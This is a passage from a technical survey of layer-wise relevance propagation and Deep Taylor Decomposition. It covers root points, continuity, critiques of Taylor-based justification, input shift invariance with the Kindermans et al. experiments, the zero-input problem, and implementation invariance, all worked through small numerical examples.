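| z+ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| zB | (2, −2) | (4/3, 5/3) | 4/3, 2/3 |

The input x2 has a negative weight but receives positive relevance from the w² and zB rules because of their root points. Under the zB rule, x2 is 5/3 at the root point but only 1 in the input, and this lower value raises the neuron's output. A root point serves the same purpose as the reference point in integrated gradients, except that every neuron has its own. Users rarely see root points because the final formulas do not require computing them, but these points also determine how a rule's relevance scores change when a constant is added to all inputs.

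The derivations require zero or negative biases. The end point of each search then has an output of zero, so there must be a root on the way. A positive bias can put the root on the wrong side of the input. This explains why LRP-0 without the bias produced reversed signs for the neuron ReLU(x1 − 2x2 + 3). The neuron outputs 2 at (1, 1) but 3 at the origin, so moving toward the origin doesn't lead to a root. The formula gives t = −2, which puts the root at (3, 3) and makes both differences x_i − x̃_i negative.

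Montavon, Samek and Müller advise forcing biases to be zero or negative during training. For networks that others had already trained, Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that receives a share of the relevance.

With suitable biases and inputs, the w², z+ and zB rules all give consistent (conservative and non-negative) attributions for the one-layer network, but these attributions can look very different. In the experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the w² and zB heatmaps were both blurred, but the zB heatmaps aligned well with the digits and the w² heatmaps aligned poorly. One reason may be that the w² rule uses only the weights to divide a neuron's relevance, so the proportions are the same for every image.

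### The training-free assumption

The relevance of a neuron deep inside a network has no such simple formula, because it depends on all the layers above. Montavon and colleagues therefore replace it with a relevance model, a simpler function of the activations in the layer below. They trained one version to predict each neuron's relevance. The other version needs no training and is what people normally mean by DTD.

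The training-free version assumes that the relevance of neuron k is its activation times a positive constant, R_k = a_k c_k. Multiplying the constant into the weights gives

R_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j (w_jk c_k) + b_k c_k)

This has the form of an ordinary ReLU neuron, so the general rule applies. The constant appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. If the z+ rule divides the relevance, the layer below receives R_j = a_j c_j, with

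c_j = Σ_k w_jk⁺ · (a_k / Σ_i a_i w_ik⁺) · c_k

If c_j is also constant, the same step applies to the next layer down, and so on to the inputs. Strictly, c_j depends on a_j, but Samek and colleagues argue that the dependence is very weak because two nested sums dilute it.

The trained and training-free models produced heatmaps of similar quality on a two-layer version of the digit network. Montavon and colleagues then applied the training-free rules to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two large image classifiers, with the zB rule in the first layer and the z+ rule above it. The resulting heatmaps covered whole objects. The older LRP rules produced sharper heatmaps that put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, but they needed different settings for each network. For example, α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse heatmaps on GoogleNet.

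The two-layer example from the first section, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = ReLU(h1 − h2), illustrates the effect of the assumption when there is little dilution. For the output neuron, the z+ rule lowers h1 until it equals h2, so h1 receives a relevance of h1 − h2 and h2 receives none. At the input (2, 1), h1 has an activation of 3 and a relevance of 2, so c is 2/3. If h1 rose to 4 while h2 stayed at 1, c would be 3/4.

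As a function of the inputs, the relevance of h1 is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2. The training-free model replaces this with (2/3)·(x1 + x2). Both expressions equal 2 at (2, 1), but only the replacement depends on x1. Expanding the true relevance gives the attribution (0, 2), the same as gradient×input, while expanding the replacement gives (4/3, 2/3), the z+ attribution. The two methods differ on this network only because the training-free model treats c as a constant.

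### Continuity

DTD was meant to be more stable than the gradient. Montavon, Samek and Müller state the requirement as continuity: if two inputs are nearly equivalent, their explanations should be too. They measure violations by the largest value, over all pairs of inputs, of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in the scores, and the denominator is the Euclidean distance between the inputs. The requirement applies only when the network's output is itself continuous.

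Their example is the function max(x1, x2) for non-negative inputs, which a small ReLU network can compute:

f(x) = max(0, 0.5·max(0, x1 − x2) + 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1) + 0.5·max(0, x1 + x2))

The output changes continuously as x2 rises above x1, but the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Gradient×input gives (1.01, 0) at the input (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at (1, 1.01). For these inputs the ratio above is about 143, and it grows without limit as they approach each other.

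At (1.01, 1), the three inner neurons have activations of 0.01, 0 and 2.01 and receive relevances of 0.005, 0 and 1.005. Under the z+ rule, the neuron for x1 − x2 passes all its relevance to x1, since x2 has a negative weight there. The neuron for x1 + x2 divides its relevance in proportion to the inputs, giving 0.505 to x1 and 0.5 to x2. The attribution is therefore (0.51, 0.5). At (1, 1.01) it is (0.5, 0.51), and the ratio is only about 1.4.

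The same contrast appeared when Montavon, Samek and Müller moved a handwritten "2" across the input of a trained network. The output varied little, but the gradient-based explanations changed sharply, and only the DTD explanations stayed reasonably continuous.

Continuity also affected how DTD treats max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in a group of neurons. In the original LRP paper, all the relevance goes to the neuron with the largest activation, so a tiny change can move the relevance from one neuron to another. Montavon and colleagues instead divide it among the neurons in proportion to their activations.

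Because of this stability, x2 receives almost half of the relevance at (1.01, 1), even though small changes in x2 leave the maximum unchanged. That makes sense to someone who wants to know that x2 was a close second, but it could mislead someone who wants to know which input determined the output.

The stability also depends on the training-free relevance model, not just on the Taylor expansion. In the earlier two-layer network, the true relevance of h1 is 2·x2 when x1 > x2 and x1 + x2 when x2 > x1. A Taylor expansion of this relevance would reproduce the jump in the LRP-0 attribution. The z+ attribution avoids the jump because the training-free model replaces this relevance with a different function.

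### Where a root point may lie

DTD's mathematical justification comes from Taylor's theorem, so it matters whether DTD meets the theorem's conditions. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) investigated this in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, after earlier work had found that explanations from some DTD rules barely depended on a network's later layers.

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, each a connected set of points with the same gradient. The first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same region as the input. If the root lies in another region, the gradient there may be entirely different, and the error has no bound.

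Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which a root may lie. The relevance of a hidden neuron depends on all the layers above it, so the root must stay where that whole upper part of the network is linear. Deep networks can have enormous numbers of linear regions, many of them tiny, so this constraint works against DTD's aim of making roots easier to find by working on one neuron at a time.

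They also dispute DTD's claim that non-positive biases guarantee a root point. The output at the origin is zero, but a neuron with a bias of −1 is off there and has a zero gradient, so the origin is not a valid root point for an input that activates the neuron. This matters little for a single neuron, because the search reaches the edge of the active region before the origin, but in a deeper network other neurons may switch on or off along the way.

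This can happen even in the two-layer network. To divide the relevance of h1 at (2, 1), the w² rule moves along the direction (1, 1) until x1 + x2 is zero, at (0.5, −0.5). Before the path reaches that root, the output y = 2·x2 falls to zero at (1, 0) and the output neuron switches off. The root therefore lies in a region where the network's gradient is zero, while the gradient at the input is (0, 2), and the w² rule includes no check for this difference.

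### Too little choice or too much

Even if every root stays in the right region, its position still has to be chosen. Sixt and Landgraf first consider roots that stay fixed while the input moves within its linear region. With one root point x̃ for the input layer, the relevances are

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If the root is the origin and the relevance there is zero, this is gradient×input. Other roots merely shift the point from which the method measures the inputs. The explanation still contains the gradient that DTD was meant to improve on, and it may still jump at the border between two regions. Nothing in the theory requires the roots to change continuously either.

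If the root points depend on the input, differentiating a relevance such as w·(a − ã(a)) gives one term from a and another from the root point ã(a). Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root function can justify any explanation.

The two-layer network has room for this even with valid roots that make every relevance zero. Suppose the root for the output neuron is (s, s), with s = 1.5·(h1 − h2). This is a root because h1 equals h2 there. The hidden neurons then have the relevances

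R_h1 = h1 − s = x1 − 2·x2,  R_h2 = s − h2 = −x1 + 4·x2

At the input (2, 1) these are 0 and 2, which sum to the output. We can choose a separate root for each hidden neuron, (4, 2) for R_h1 and (104, 26) for R_h2. Each relevance is zero at its own root, and both roots satisfy x1 > x2 > 0, so they lie in the same linear region as the input.

The expansion of R_h1 gives x1 a score of 1·(2 − 4) = −2 and x2 a score of −2·(1 − 2) = 2. The expansion of R_h2 gives them −1·(2 − 104) = 102 and 4·(1 − 26) = −100. In total, x1 receives 100 and x2 receives −98. These scores satisfy conservation, although x1 has no effect on the output anywhere in the region. Moving the two roots can produce any other pair of scores that sums to 2.

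Nobody would choose such distant roots in practice, and Montavon and colleagues prefer roots near the input. But even among nearby roots, the restrictions on direction leave several reasonable choices. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the allowed range of the inputs does not determine a unique rule. They contrast DTD with Shapley values, which are the only way to divide a total among players that satisfies a certain set of four axioms, while DTD has no comparable uniqueness result.

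Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function would remove the borders between regions, so a root could lie anywhere, but the higher-order terms would no longer vanish. Each layer of expansion would add another order of derivative, so a network with n layers would need derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf note that nobody knows how these chains of derivatives behave.

### Checking the roots of a random network

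Sixt and Landgraf also computed the roots explicitly for a network with three ReLU layers of ten units each, random weights and non-positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs that produced an output above 0.1, then compared the network's gradient at each input with its gradient at the root points. Points in the same linear region have equal gradients, but equal gradients do not prove that two points share a region, so the test favored DTD.

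The theorem requires every root to have the same gradient as the input, but with the γ rule at γ = 1, only 38.70% did. Exactly the same network output as the input was found for 13.85% of the roots. Such a root cannot explain the output, because moving from the input to the root does not change it. LRP-0, the w² rule and the z+ rule also fell short of 100% agreement in gradients.

The experiment was meant to refute a general guarantee, and one small untrained network is enough to do that. It is weaker evidence of how often the roots go wrong in trained image classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because they can have many more linear regions.

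The exact percentages also call for some caution because the published pseudocode does not match the derivation. In the derivation, the distance to the root is t = z_j / Σ_i w_ij v_i, but the pseudocode replaces z_j with the relevance R_j. The two are equal only if the constant c_j is 1. For h1 in the two-layer example, the z+ rule should move from (2, 1) to the origin. The pseudocode uses the relevance of 2 instead of the activation of 3, so it stops at (2/3, 1/3), where h1 still has an activation of 1.

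Sixt and Landgraf checked their relevances against Captum, a widely used software library, and found differences below 10⁻⁸. This check would not reveal a misplaced root, because the pseudocode's step produces the correct relevance anyway. Exact roots might therefore change the figure of 38.70%. But the method would still lack a mechanism for keeping roots in the right region, and the w² example above fails even with an exact root.

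The z+ and zB rules are still well defined, and their conservation and positivity follow from the formulas without Taylor's theorem. Experiments have to determine whether the rules are useful, such as the same paper's re-examination of a visual question-answering benchmark. The derivation can't guarantee that a deep network's z+ heatmap is a Taylor expansion of that network.

### A game that produces the αβ rule

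Montavon and colleagues derived only one of the αβ rules, the z+ rule. The general DTD formula can reproduce others for a single neuron, but the roots may be unsuitable. In the earlier example of ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 1) at (2, 1), with α = 2, β = 1 and the bias left out of the pools, the direction (1, 1) yields the αβ scores, 4 and −2. Its root is (0, −1), which is impossible if the inputs are activations of ReLU neurons, since these cannot be negative. The negative score also conflicts with the training-free assumption that relevance is an activation times a positive constant.

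*Playing the Network Backward* derives the rule without a root point. It describes the backward pass as a game between two players, who start at the output neuron and move down through the network. If a neuron is inactive, the current player stops. Otherwise the game continues through either the neuron's positive weights or its negative weights, and the turn passes to the opponent if it goes through the negative ones.

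The player must then choose a neuron i in the layer below. The value of each choice is the logarithm of the size of its contribution, Q_i = log |a_i w_ij|. The game also rewards randomness in the choice, measured by entropy, with a temperature τ that sets the strength of this reward. The best strategy chooses i with a probability proportional to

exp(Q_i / τ) = |a_i w_ij|^(1/τ)

At τ = 1 the exponential cancels the logarithm, and each neuron's probability is its contribution divided by the total of its pool, as in the αβ rule. The parameters α and β set the weights of the paths through positive and negative contributions. A neuron's relevance is the explained output multiplied by the difference between the weighted visits to the neuron on one player's turn and those on the other's. The paper proves that this relevance equals the αβ attribution for ReLU networks. The stabilizer ε corresponds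 to an option to leave the game with a payoff of log ε.

The derivation also shows that lowering τ concentrates relevance on larger contributions. Contributions of 2 and 1 receive 2/3 and 1/3 of the relevance at τ = 1, but 4/5 and 1/5 at τ = 0.5. As τ approaches zero, all the relevance goes to the largest contribution.

The paper describes its results as "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities", because the network does not determine which game to play. The game explains why the αβ rule divides each pool in proportion, but the user must still choose α, β and τ. In tests on the image classifier ViT-B/16, a version with τ = 0.4 and some further changes raised a score for agreement with object outlines from 0.509 to 0.711, but did worse than the original αβ rule in pixel-deletion tests.

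## Invariance to a constant shift of the input

Programmers often code the pixels of handwritten digits as 0 for black and 1 for white, but −1 and 0 would work just as well. A trained network can switch between the two conventions with a small correction to its biases, and its predictions stay the same. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) shows that the switch nevertheless changes the explanations produced by several methods, including LRP-0.

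Kindermans et al. argue that an explanation should respond to a transformation of the input only as much as the model does, a requirement they call input invariance. Their experiments test only constant shifts, so the narrower term "input shift invariance" describes the results better.

### The same network with shifted inputs

Add a constant vector m to every input, so that x becomes x + m. The entries of m may differ from pixel to pixel, but they are the same for every image. To cancel the shift, change the bias of each neuron j in the first layer to

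b_j′ = b_j − Σ_i w_ij m_i

The neuron's weighted sum is then

z_j′ = Σ_i w_ij (x_i + m_i) + b_j − Σ_i w_ij m_i = Σ_i w_ij x_i + b_j = z_j

The first-layer activations are unchanged, and so is everything the network computes from them, including the output. The derivatives with respect to the inputs also stay the same, because they depend only on the weights and on which neurons are active. The two networks are not functionally equivalent, since the second produces the same output for x + m as the first does for x. Input shift invariance is therefore a separate requirement from implementation invariance.

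The layers above the first have the same weights, biases and activations in both networks, so the LRP backward pass assigns the same relevance to the first hidden layer, whichever rules the user chooses for the upper layers. Only the last step, from the first hidden layer to the inputs, can produce a difference.

The neuron ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1) from the discussion of conservation outputs 2 at (1, 1). With m = (−1, −1), the input becomes (0, 0) and the bias becomes −1 + 2 + 1 = 2. The neuron is now ReLU(2x1 + x2 + 2), and its output is still 2.

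Before the shift, LRP-0 assigned relevance 2 and 1 to the inputs and −1 to the bias. After the shift, both inputs contribute zero to the weighted sum, so LRP-0 assigns them zero relevance and all 2 units go to the bias. The z+ rule is undefined in this case because there are no positive input contributions, which makes its ratio 0/0.

### Which rules change

The general DTD rule lets us check several rules at once. It divides the relevance R_j of each neuron in proportion to w_ij v_i, where v is the direction toward the root point. The shift changes neither the weights nor R_j, so the attribution stays the same whenever v stays the same.

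The w² rule uses the weights as the direction, so it is shift invariant. LRP-0 without the bias uses v_i = x_i, and the z+ rule does so for inputs with positive weights, so both change with the encoding. The zB rule uses x_i − l_i where the weight is positive and x_i − h_i where it is negative, with l_i and h_i the lowest and highest allowed values. It is invariant only if the user moves these bounds along with the data, so that m_i cancels in both differences.

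The share of an input is proportional to w_ij (x_i − x̃_i), so it stays the same under a shift of m if the root point x̃ also moves by m. In the example, with a pixel range of 0 to 1, the zB root moves from (1/3, 1/3) to (−2/3, −2/3), and the w² root moves from (0.2, 0.6) to (−0.8, −0.4).

LRP-0 with the bias included, LRP-ε, the αβ rule and the γ rule all divide relevance according to the products x_i w_ij, so their attributions change when the input is shifted. The flat rule, which some users apply to the lowest layers, gives every connected input an equal share regardless of its value, so the shift does not affect its attributions.

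| First-layer rule | Relevance of x1, x2 before the shift | After the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP-0, bias counted | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 4/3, 2/3 | 0/0 |
| αβ, α = 2, β = 1, bias counted | 8/3, 4/3 | 0, 0 |
| γ, γ = 1, bias counted | 8/5, 4/5 | 0, 0 |
| z+ | 4/3, 2/3 | 0/0 |
| w² | 8/5, 2/5 | 8/5, 2/5 |
| zB, bounds moved to −1 and 0 | 4/3, 2/3 | 4/3, 2/3 |
| zB, bounds kept at 0 and 1 | 4/3, 2/3 | 0/0 |
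| Flat | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With a stabilizer in the denominator, each 0/0 becomes a zero and the heatmap for this neuron is empty.

The shift also made the negative bias positive, although the DTD derivations require biases that are zero or negative. The zB rule still has a root, because the allowed input with the lowest pre-activation moved from (0, 0) to (−1, −1) and the pre-activation is −1 at both. For LRP-0 without the bias, the search path leads to the origin, where the shifted neuron outputs 2, so it contains no root. The encoding of the data therefore affects whether the bias condition holds, but not whether a zB root exists.

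### A direction estimated from the data

PatternAttribution, an earlier method by Kindermans and others, is invariant for a different reason. It assumes that an input mixes a signal, which carries the information the task needs, with a distractor, which does not. It uses training data to estimate the direction in which inputs vary with a neuron's output, then follows this direction to find the root point.

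For a neuron with weights w and weighted sum y, the root point and the direction a are

x̃ = x − a (w · x),  with w · a = 1

In a linear model, the direction is

a = cov[x, y] / (w · cov[x, y])

and each input receives the share w_i a_i of the neuron's relevance. Adding a constant to the inputs changes their means but not their covariances, so a stays the same.

If the inputs x1 and x2 of the neuron above are uncorrelated in the training data and have equal variance, their covariances with y are proportional to the weights, and PatternAttribution gives the same scores as the w² rule, 8/5 and 2/5. If x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, both covariances are the same and the scores are 4/3 and 2/3. The shift affects neither result. Like the w² rule, PatternAttribution divides a given neuron's relevance in the same proportions for every image.

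A neuron followed by a ReLU needs a modified estimate, because only the samples that activate it matter. Kindermans and colleagues give

a = (E₊[x y] − E₊[x] E[y]) / (w · (E₊[x y] − E₊[x] E[y]))

where E₊ is the average over samples with positive y. Read literally, this formula is not quite invariant, because E[y] has no plus sign. If E[y] is the average over all samples, a shift adds m·(E₊[y] − E[y]) to the numerator, which is zero only when the two averages agree. Suppose the training data for the example neuron consist of the four inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. The scores at (1, 1) are then about 1.45 and 0.55 before the shift, and 0 and 2 after it. Averaging y over the positive samples as well makes the numerator a true covariance and restores the invariance. The published PatternAttribution heatmaps did match across the shift, so the code may have used the matching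 average, or the difference may have been too small to see.

### Digits, a checkerboard and a cat

The first network in the experiments had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each and was trained for ten epochs on MNIST handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The second was a copy with its first-layer biases adjusted for pixel values between −1 and 0. Both classified 98.3% of the test images correctly.

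Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet each gave identical heatmaps for the two networks. The latter two methods trace which input patterns excite the neurons, without dividing up the output. Gradient×input gave different heatmaps because it multiplies the unchanged gradient by a changed input. DTD's heatmaps differed with the root point of LRP-0 but not with that of PatternAttribution.

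For integrated gradients, the result depended on the reference point. The heatmap changed with an all-zero reference image but stayed the same with a black one, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which shifted from 0 to −1 along with the images. The two references are identical in the original encoding, but after the shift an all-zero image is white.

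The second test replaced the uniform shift with a checkerboard pattern that changed only some of the pixels. With this shift, even the black reference gave different heatmaps, in which the checkerboard was visible. The black reference is a uniform image filled with the lowest value in the dataset, so it cannot match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. A reference that held each pixel's own lowest value would have matched it, although the experiments did not include one. The zB rule likewise needs separate bounds for each pixel to be invariant to a checkerboard shift.

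In the third test, the shift produced a heatmap chosen in advance. If ŝ is the desired attribution for a particular image x̂, the shift

m = ŝ / ∇f(x̂) − x̂

with the division taken pixel by pixel, makes gradient×input equal to ŝ. Kindermans's group used a hand-drawn cat as ŝ and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3, so that the digit also stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the explanation of a digit. It showed up in gradient×input, in LRP-0 and in integrated gradients with either reference, though the shift had been designed for gradient×input alone.

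| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard | Cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient×input | changes | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | changes | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | same | changes | changes |
| DTD with the LRP-0 root | changes | changes | changes |
| DTD with the PatternAttribution root | same | same | same |

SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image. In the tests with the uniform shift, it was invariant exactly when the underlying method was.

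Conservation does not prevent this either. Suppose someone wants the example neuron to show a score of −1 for x1 and 3 for x2. The gradient is (2, 1), so the shifted input has to be (−0.5, 3) and the shift is m = (−1.5, 2). The corrected bias is −1 + 3 − 2 = 0. At the shifted input, the neuron still outputs −1 + 3 = 2, and LRP-0 returns the desired scores. These scores sum to the output, with nothing assigned to the bias. The original input scores sum to 3 for the same output of 2, so the new explanation would do better than the original on a check of the total.

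A person looking at the heatmap would notice a cat. The researchers point out that people can't check explanations for sound or text this way, because a distorted explanation looks much like any other.

These tests cover less of LRP and DTD than the paper's broad wording suggests, because LRP-0 is the only classical propagation rule they include. In their digit experiment with the zB rule, Montavon and colleagues coded the images from −0.5 to 1.5 and set the bounds to the same values. A user who matches the bounds to the input range in this way gets the same heatmap after a uniform shift, because the bounds shift with the input.

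### Features coded as zero

Constant shifts are routine outside image recognition. Converting kelvin to degrees Celsius subtracts 273.15 from every temperature, and climate scientists often replace raw measurements with their deviations from an average. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) therefore repeated the shift experiment with explanation methods that geoscientists use.

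They first built a task with a known answer. Each image had 65 by 65 pixels and contained circular and square frames. Frame pixels had the value 1 and all other pixels 0. A convolutional network had to decide which shape covered more area. After training on 450,000 images, it was right slightly more than 99% of the time. Frames of the shape that covers more area should count as evidence for the decision, frames of the other shape as evidence against it, and the empty background as neither.

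On the original images, a composite of LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule (α = 1, β = 0) in the convolutional layers matched the correct attribution best, with a correlation between 0.8 and 0.9 in the examples shown.

Then the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel and corrected the biases. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Under LRP-0, the αβ rule and the composite, the bodies of the frames received no relevance, and most of these heatmaps showed only the outlines. This is probably because a first-layer neuron at the edge of a frame also receives input from some background pixels, and only those pixels could receive relevance, since their values were nonzero. Gradient×input and integrated gradients with a zero reference failed in the same way.

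Mamalakis and colleagues call this behaviour "ignorant to zero input". It affects every rule that divides relevance in proportion to x_i w_ij, because that product is zero when x_i is. On the original images the flaw had helped, since the zeros were background and should receive no relevance. A new network trained on the shifted images gave very similar heatmaps, so the problem does not depend on the artificial correction of the biases. It can arise whenever zero is an informative value in the training data.

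The methods that passed the test were plain and smoothed gradients, PatternAttribution, Deep SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values that compares an input with training data) and the composite with a flat rule in the lowest layer. On the original images, however, the composite with the flat rule had a correlation of about 0.7 with the correct attribution, lower than that of the composite without it, and its heatmaps were coarser. In a second task, the network counted atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) from maps of two wind components and water vapour. The flat rule could show which places mattered but not which of the three variables, because it treats all three the same.

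The w² rule also avoids the zero-input problem, again by ignoring the input values when it divides a neuron's relevance. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this rule to the first layer in all experiments on agents that act on images.

The zB rule does use the input values, and it also gives some features no relevance because of their value. A feature with a positive weight gets none at its lowest value, and a feature with a negative weight gets none at its highest. For example, with inputs between 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 at (1, 0), and the rule assigns all of it to x1. When the data are shifted, the lowest and highest values shift with them, so a black pixel that got no relevance before the shift still gets none. Under LRP-0, the pixels that get no relevance are those whose shade is encoded as zero, which changes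 with the encoding.

### Whether the reference point should move

One can object that the shift changes what the heatmap measures. LRP-0 and gradient×input measure each pixel's contribution relative to an all-zero picture, which is black if black is encoded as 0 and white if white is. A digit differs from a black picture in its strokes and from a white picture in its background, so one would expect the two heatmaps to differ. On this view, nothing is wrong with the methods, and a person who shifts the data has to shift the reference point as well.

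*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* supports this reading with the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection with three variables. Gradient×input approximates the difference between the output at x and the output at zero:

f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In the raw coordinates, the scores explain a departure from zero, an equilibrium that the chaotic system never visits. If the user first standardizes the variables, which subtracts their means, zero becomes the average state. A variable close to its average then appropriately receives little relevance.

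The paper also describes later work by Mamalakis and others on a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a map of zeros as the reference, the attribution addressed why the network predicted 15.4°C rather than 0°C, and it highlighted the tropics and subtropics. With the 1850 to 1880 average as the reference, it addressed why 2022 was warmer than that period, and it highlighted land and the mid-latitude oceans. A scientist might reasonably want either reference.

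The objection also weakens one of the examples against zero-blind methods. Mamalakis and colleagues consider the function Σ_i cos(x_i) at x = 0, where each term equals 1 but gradient×input assigns zero to every feature. This is correct if the reference is zero, since the input does not differ from it. If the reference is instead π/2 for every feature, where every cosine is zero, each feature contributes 1. They themselves suggest reading such heatmaps as comparisons with a blank image.

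Kindermans and colleagues reply that no method determines its own reference point. The user has to choose one, and different choices produce different heatmaps even for the same image in the same encoding. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image for pictures and a zero vector for text, but other kinds of data have no such obvious choice. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that the choice is harder for satellite images because they contain several spectral bands.

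The objection holds for a uniform shift, where both heatmaps are legitimate answers to different questions, so the original paper's charge of "incorrect attribution" is too strong for this case. The objection is weaker for the shift that contains the cat. A zero input in the shifted network corresponds to −m in the original one, which is a faint negative of the cat and the other traces in the shift. Nobody would choose this image as a standard of comparison, and a user who knows only the shifted network cannot tell that it is being used as one.

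A practical remedy follows from taking the objection seriously. If each feature's training mean is subtracted before the first layer, any constant shift cancels, because the mean moves by m too:

(x_i + m_i) − (mean_i + m_i) = x_i − mean_i

When normalization subtracts the mean from the input, LRP-0 always measures contributions relative to that mean. Kindermans and colleagues mention normalization as a solution for the shifts they tested, but they do not consider it systematic because it would not correct for other transformations. Normalization also does not establish whether the mean is the right reference for the question being asked.

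### References built into LRP rules

A user of integrated gradients can show the reference image next to the heatmap, but LRP has no single reference image because each neuron has its own root point. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes the γ rule's root point as the result of shrinking all of a neuron's inputs toward zero, with the positive contributors shrunk more strongly.

A user who picks a rule therefore also picks a reference, often without knowing it. On the Lorenz network, scores from LRP-ε and the γ rule correlated at 0.95 with gradient×input, while scores from the αβ rule correlated at only 0.68, even though the αβ rule was used in just one layer and LRP-ε in the rest.

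Other recent work also examines this implicit choice of reference point. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that explanation methods generally ignore it and that this often leads to imprecise or wrong interpretations. Li, Liang and Zheng (2025), in *WB-LRP*, propose an LRP variant whose reference depends on the network's weights. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, summarize the reason for doing so: the references of existing rules ignore either the weights or the sample's features, and a weight-dependent reference changes which evidence the heatmap highlights.

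That description fits two of the rules above well. The LRP-0 direction points toward zero whatever the weights are, and the w² direction follows the weights whatever the sample is. The description fits the z+ and zB rules less well, at least as DTD derives them, because their directions depend on both the weights and the sample. A rule that depends on the weights may or may not be shift invariant. The shift leaves the weights unchanged, so a direction computed from them, as in the w² rule, stays the same. A fixed reference point computed from the weights would also stay the same, but the data would move away from it.

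Changes of units often rescale a feature as well as shifting it, and some rules are invariant to only one of these changes. Suppose a new unit makes the values of x1 ten times as large, and the network compensates by reducing the weight from 2 to 0.2. In the neuron ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1), the contribution of x1 is still 0.2 · 10 = 2, so LRP-0 gives the same scores as before. The w² rule uses the squared weights and ignores the inputs, so its score for x1 falls from 1.6 to about 0.08, and x2 receives nearly all the relevance.

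The w² rule is therefore a poor way to obtain shift invariance for data in mixed units, such as temperatures and wind speeds. The zB rule with matching bounds passes both tests, because the rescaling cancels in every product of a weight and a distance to a bound. PatternAttribution with true covariances also passes both. The zB rule requires the range of every feature, and PatternAttribution requires training data, while LRP-0 and the w² rule require neither.

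## Implementation invariance: equal functions, different explanations

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights or different numbers of neurons or layers. The axiom of implementation invariance, from Sundararajan and colleagues, requires an attribution method to give such networks identical attributions at every input. They had described the property a year earlier, without calling it an axiom, in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016). That paper shows a pair of equivalent networks that receive different scores from LRP and several other methods.

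Their argument starts from the definition of attribution as assigning credit for an output to the inputs, which does not mention how the network is built. A practical reason is that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so several settings of the weights can produce the same function, and the random starting point may determine which setting training reaches. An explanation that differs between these settings depends partly on chance.

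*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that if a method lacks implementation invariance, its scores may carry information about the architecture. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats an explanation as a simple model fitted to the network's function near one input. A method that gives different explanations for the same function cannot be such a fit, so the paper excludes methods with modified backward passes from its framework.

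Any method that uses only the network's outputs satisfies the axiom, because equivalent networks return the same outputs. Methods based on ordinary gradients satisfy it too, but most LRP rules do not.

### Why gradients are invariant

Backpropagation uses the hidden neurons h_k to compute a gradient, but the result does not depend on them. The chain rule states that

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_k ∂f/∂h_k · ∂h_k/∂x_i

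The left side depends only on the function. A different network that computes the same function has different hidden neurons and different terms on the right, but those terms must add up to the same derivative. Integrated gradients is also implementation invariant because it averages these derivatives.

Sundararajan and colleagues describe LRP as a method that replaces derivatives with discrete slopes, meaning the change in a neuron's output between two points divided by the change in its input. They say the same of DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and others that propagates differences from a reference point. The chain rule, they argue, fails for such slopes:

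(f(x) − f(x′)) / (g(x) − g(x′)) ≠ (f(x) − f(x′)) / (h(x) − h(x′)) · (h(x) − h(x′)) / (g(x) − g(x′))

As printed, the two sides are equal, because the difference in h cancels whenever it is not zero. The failure therefore does not occur in a chain of single neurons. It can occur only at a neuron with several inputs, where the method has to divide one change among them and the division depends on which quantities meet at that neuron.

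### Two networks for one function

The appendix of the 2017 paper contains an example of this:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks differ only in where they subtract 1. If x1 is at least 1, then ReLU(x1) − 1 equals ReLU(x1 − 1), so the outputs agree. If x1 is below 1, the input to the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output zero.

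At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1. In f, the hidden neurons contribute 3 and −1 to the output neuron, and the bias contributes another −1. LRP-0 without the bias divides by 3 − 1 = 2, so x1 receives 1.5 and x2 receives −0.5. In g, the 1 is subtracted in the first hidden neuron, so the contributions are 2 and −1. These sum to 1, so the inputs receive 2 and −1. Sundararajan and colleagues report the same LRP scores. DeepLIFT also gives these scores with the origin as reference point, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

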